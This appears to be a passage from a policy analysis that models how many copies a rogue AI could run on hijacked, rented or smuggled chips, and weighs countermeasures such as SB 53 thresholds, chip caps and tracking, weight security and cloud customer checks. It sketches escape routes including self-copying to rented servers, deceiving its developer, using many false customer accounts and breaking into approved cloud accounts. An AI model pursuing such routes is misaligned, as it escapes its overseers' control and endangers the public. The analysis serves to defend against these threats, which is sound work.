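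| Compression | Hardware per instance | Anyone with the weights or enough of a model's text | Up to tenfold a year in model size at a given score | A small model that matches last year's large one | Private weights and outputs |
| Training hardware | Hardware within reach right after training | The developer, or an AI that misuses its machines | With the amount of training text | Unexplained jobs on the developer's chips | Other work for the chips, internal monitoring |
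| World's existing computers | Hardware within reach of an agent that need not buy it | A rogue AI or a thief | About 2.6-fold a year for AI chips | Unexplained bills, slow machines | Better security, customer checks |

According to Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, spending on the largest training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year. Developers are therefore steadily using up the budget overhang. Cheaper chips and smaller models let both a rogue AI and its opponents run more copies, without giving the rogue AI a larger share of the total. To get a larger share, it has to take over other people's machines or earn money faster than other people do.

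### How many copies a rogue AI could run

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Suppose a rogue AI gains access to 0.001, 0.1 or 1 percent of them, and each runs 10 to 40 instances. By the earlier figures for Kimi K2.6, an H100-equivalent can run that many instances if each has roughly 14,000 to 40,000 tokens of context, but only 1.8 if each has 128,000.

| Share of the stock | H100-equivalents | Yearly rent at October's price | Instances at 10 to 40 each | Instances with long contexts |
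|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 200 | $4.8 million | 2,000 to 8,000 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | $480 million | 200,000 to 800,000 | 36,000 |
| 1% | 200,000 | $4.8 billion | 2 million to 8 million | 360,000 |

The first row is closest to what a rogue AI could plausibly rent today. The middle row is near the upper limit of the earlier example of 3,400 hijacked servers, which assumed eight H100s in each. One percent of the stock is more than a quarter of the computing power of one of the largest data centers, which Amazon operates for Anthropic and Epoch AI estimates at about 700,000 H100s. An AI would probably have to control much of a large data center to obtain that much computing power.

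Smugglers do move chips on this scale, though. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that they brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If each was about as fast as an H100, that is more than 2 percent of the stock. But the smuggling took two years, and the smugglers had paying customers with buildings to put the chips in.

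The assumption of 10 to 40 instances per H100-equivalent can be tested directly. An Artificial Analysis benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a computer system and measures how many agents the system can run at once, per megawatt, at an acceptable speed. A thousand H100s in a data center draw about one megawatt, so the assumption implies 10,000 to 40,000 agents per megawatt on that generation of chips.

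### What a year adds

If a rogue AI used 0.1 percent of the stock and ran 20 instances per H100-equivalent, it would have 400,000 instances. The number it could run a year later depends on how it gets its hardware.

A smaller model with the same ability helps in either case, but by less than the reduction in size suggests. Puri found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section is replaced by one with 10 billion parameters and half as many layers. The weights shrink from 200 gigabytes to 20, but the cache for each token only halves. A server with eight H100s then holds 378 short-text instances instead of 134, or 2.8 times as many.

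An AI that hijacks a constant share of the world's chips also gains as the stock grows, by about 2.6 times a year. An AI that spends a constant amount of money gains from cheaper chips instead, by a factor of 1.49 a year at Epoch AI's rate or 1.37 at the rate Rahman uses.

| | Constant share of the stock | Constant budget |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Smaller model (2.8) | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
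| Larger stock (2.6) | 2.9 million | Does not apply |
| Cheaper chips (1.49) | Already included | 1.7 million |

On a constant budget, the AI's share of the world's hardware falls from 0.1 percent to 0.057 percent over the year, even though its number of instances quadruples. The figure of 1.7 million also depends on rents falling as chips get cheaper, but H100 rents rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. After such a rise, the same budget would cover 28 percent less hardware, enough for about 810,000 instances of the smaller model.

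### Counting the same gain twice

The three factors cannot all be multiplied together, because the growth of the stock already includes the effect of cheaper chips. Sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count, but a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, so higher spending accounts for a factor of only about 1.7. Multiplying the stock's growth factor of 2.6 by 1.49 would count the fall in prices twice and raise the estimate from 2.9 million instances to 4.3 million.

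Using prices per token causes larger errors. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. This fall reflects smaller models, cheaper chips and better software for serving many users. Multiplying the mistaken 4.3 million by 9 would give 39 million instances, and multiplying it by 900 would give 3.9 billion.

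The 4.6-fold yearly growth in the stock's capacity for running agents already includes the 2.6-fold growth in computing power, so only the remaining factor of 1.8 is new. It comes from chips that have more memory and faster connections relative to their processing speed. Including it would raise the estimate for a constant share from 2.9 million to about 5 million, provided the AI obtained the newer chips and not just the old ones.

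### Which assumption moves the result most

| Assumption | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Context per instance | 128,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 39 |
| Gain from smaller models in a year | None | Tenfold | 10 |
| Growth of price-performance in a year | 1.3-fold | 1.66-fold | 1.3 |
| Growth of the stock in a year | 2.6-fold | 3-fold | 1.2 |

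The share a rogue AI could take over affects the estimate far more than any other number, and it has the least evidence behind it. The factor of 1,000 reflects how little anyone knows about this share. Researchers have measured chip prices and sales most carefully, but the differences between those estimates hardly change the result by comparison.

The low value for smaller models applies to an AI that will run only its own weights, because another model might have different aims. Smaller models built by other people would help such an AI only if it learned from them how to compress itself.

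The rows also depend on each other. An AI that reaches a large share by infecting household devices would mostly get machines that can't hold a capable model, whereas one that takes over part of a data center would get fewer but much better ones. Combining the highest share with the most instances per chip therefore assumes that the AI hijacks data centers, where security is best.

### Thresholds for training

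A training threshold determines which models a rule covers, so that a government can learn about or prevent a dangerous model before many copies exist. It does not change either term of the formula.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the developer of such a model has revenue above $500 million a year, it must publish how it handles catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

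The law lets developers train models of any size. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a retreat from an earlier bill by the same state senator, which would have regulated developers more directly. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. The duty to report incidents has a gap that matters for rogue AI, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model copied itself to rented servers and hurt nobody, its developer might have to report this only if the model had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

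*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower thresholds in a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. It would have banned DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and required approval for Covenant-72B, the largest training run conducted over the internet.

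Thresholds lose force as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would then take 10^24 after

log(10^26 / 10^24) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which would stretch this to almost nine years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses two families of Llama models to estimate a four- to fivefold gain each year, but its confidence intervals run from almost no gain to tenfold. So nobody can say in advance when a threshold will be out of date. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

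Distillation can get around a threshold faster. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86 percent on the AIME mathematics test, slightly more than a 235-billion-parameter model that took nearly 60,000 times as much computing to train. That ratio must leave out the small model's pretraining, because training 8 billion parameters on only one trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and 60,000 times that is almost six times the largest training run Epoch AI lists. But the small model could still fall below SB 53's threshold, because the law's definition counts the computing used for a model's original and later training and doesn't mention the model it was distilled from.

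Lowering the thresholds would quickly affect ordinary users. Puri compared the computing needed for disinformation, fraud and deepfake campaigns with that needed for ordinary work such as transcribing customers' calls, filtering spam and predicting the shapes of proteins. Each of the ordinary tasks needed more, so lower thresholds would block hospitals and call centers before they stopped criminals.

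The treaty's designers would restrict research on better algorithms for the same reason. Their plan bans any group of chips faster than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection, and after that inspectors would have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They say the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

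Slower progress has a side effect that favors cheating. Rahman uses an earlier formula for the longest training run worth doing,

longest useful run = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and investment. When all three grow quickly, a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money soon overtakes one who started early. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months. If a treaty cut growth to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, the limit would rise to two years, so that a secret project could get far more out of the same hardware. It would also have to stay secret for two years.

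Thresholds are still useful because the richest developers usually reach a new ability first. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that overseeing those developers can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want the companies to tell governments what their models can do, so that others can prepare during the months before the same ability spreads. A rule such as SB 53 is much better suited to that purpose than to controlling the models that come later.

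### Limits on making chips

A cap on chip production reduces the stock, and it would be feasible because so few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could, in the worst case, halt production.

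A cap on chip sales would have a modest effect on the estimate at first. If manufacturers had to hold sales at 2026's level of about 33 million H100-equivalents, the stock would reach about 86 million by the end of 2027. If sales grew 2.5-fold again, it would reach about 136 million. A rogue AI with a constant share of the stock would have 37 percent fewer instances under the cap, and so would everyone trying to stop it. The cap would have a larger effect over several years. It would also reduce the hardware available at the end of a pause in training, which is the main reason to combine the cap with a pause.

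A production cap would make AI scarcer and more expensive for customers, and Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would each have to restrain some of their most valuable companies. No such cap is in force, and only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one.

### Tracking the chips that exist

Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are. A register makes it harder to accumulate chips secretly, but it doesn't change the total stock.

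The United States may soon adopt a limited version. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling to China by requiring a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress is negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense act, whose final text should appear in December. The government would then have up to a year to impose the requirement.

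The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. In November Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't comment. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill lets officials choose periodic audits instead of location signals. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

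The act has a larger gap when applied to a rogue AI, because it covers exported chips, while about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States. Tracking a chip's location also doesn't reveal what the chip is running, so it wouldn't detect an AI that rents or hijacks a server at its registered location. Tracking helps mainly against an AI whose human partners buy chips and set them up in secret, and in an emergency the authorities could use it to find which buildings to switch off.

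How well inspectors could find such a building depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centers with the power of about 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if their owners don't try to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. About a million of the 20.2 million chips they count may have no traceable owner. Given the 10,000 threshold, the 200 H100-equivalents in the lowest case would be nearly impossible to find from outside, while inspectors might find 20,000 in one place. That threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

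Rahman's paper, from May 2026, finds that a determined developer could divide a training run among many small sites, each too small for any proposed register to cover. Such a run could exceed every threshold that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed. The hardware would cost a couple of million dollars to exceed the treaty's threshold and several billion to exceed California's. Rahman estimates these costs by extrapolating from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training together to runs with hundreds or thousands of copies, so the highest estimates are very uncertain.

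Rahman still thinks inspectors can catch such a project if they combine several methods. The paper recommends a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a rule that counts a site's memory as well as its speed. The memory rule alone would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, and slowing everyone's connections would be an extreme burden on the public. Whistleblowers are effective because a scattered project needs many people to install and repair its machines. An AI that rents all its servers online needs no such staff, so nobody would be in a position to report it.

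The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic about large data centers. It concludes that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for them within a few years, partly by installing special monitoring hardware. For some other AI activities, it expects technical and political obstacles to prevent agreement.

### Protecting the weights

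If a model's weights never leave the developer's data center, no exact copy can run anywhere else. Keeping them there is the only measure that can reduce the estimated number of outside instances to zero, however large the hardware stock and whatever the other factors.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers designed to protect models even from the intelligence services of powerful states. These data centers strictly separate their systems and use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says companies can build them now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency services.

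The size of the leading models makes theft easier to prevent. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters take up as much data as 31 million answers of 20,000 tokens each. Limiting how much data can go to any one destination could stop a copy from leaving while hardly affecting customers.

A developer that isolated its models this way while its rivals didn't would probably lose business. Companies earn much of their money from agents that browse the web, run programs and work inside customers' systems, and these agents all need outside connections. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard for that security. One of Anthropic's two reasons for delaying its next model was to protect its weights better.

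Securing the weights also leaves several of the earlier routes open. A model can misuse the machines it already runs on, and its text can be used to train a student model elsewhere. Going by the average lag in early 2026, anyone can download an open-weight model of similar ability four to six months later. Weight protection is therefore most effective in the first months after a new ability appears, when only the leading developers have it.

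### Checking cloud customers

Providers that verify who rents their chips reduce how much computing power a rogue AI can get with money. They could confirm a customer's identity, ask what a large order is for and keep new accounts small. If an unverified customer could rent only one server with eight H100s, an AI would need 25 false customers to reach 200 H100s and 2,500 to reach 20,000. Managing 25 seems feasible for a capable criminal. Among 2,500, some would almost certainly fail a check, and investigators could then look for similar accounts.

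SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers and to be able to shut down a customer's training, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California's SB 53 contains no such requirement. Only two of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks.

Providers already know who pays for each chip, so the checks would cost them less than a new register would cost governments. The main objections concern privacy and competition. Small companies and researchers would have to explain their work to firms that sell rival AI products, and customers who disliked that could move to providers in countries without such rules. A rogue AI could do the same, so a rule in one country would reduce its choice of servers more than the total computing power it could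 use.

Identity checks also fail when an AI breaks into a legitimate company's cloud account. The AI can then rent chips under a name the provider has already approved, so only unusual spending, or work the owner never ordered, would reveal it.
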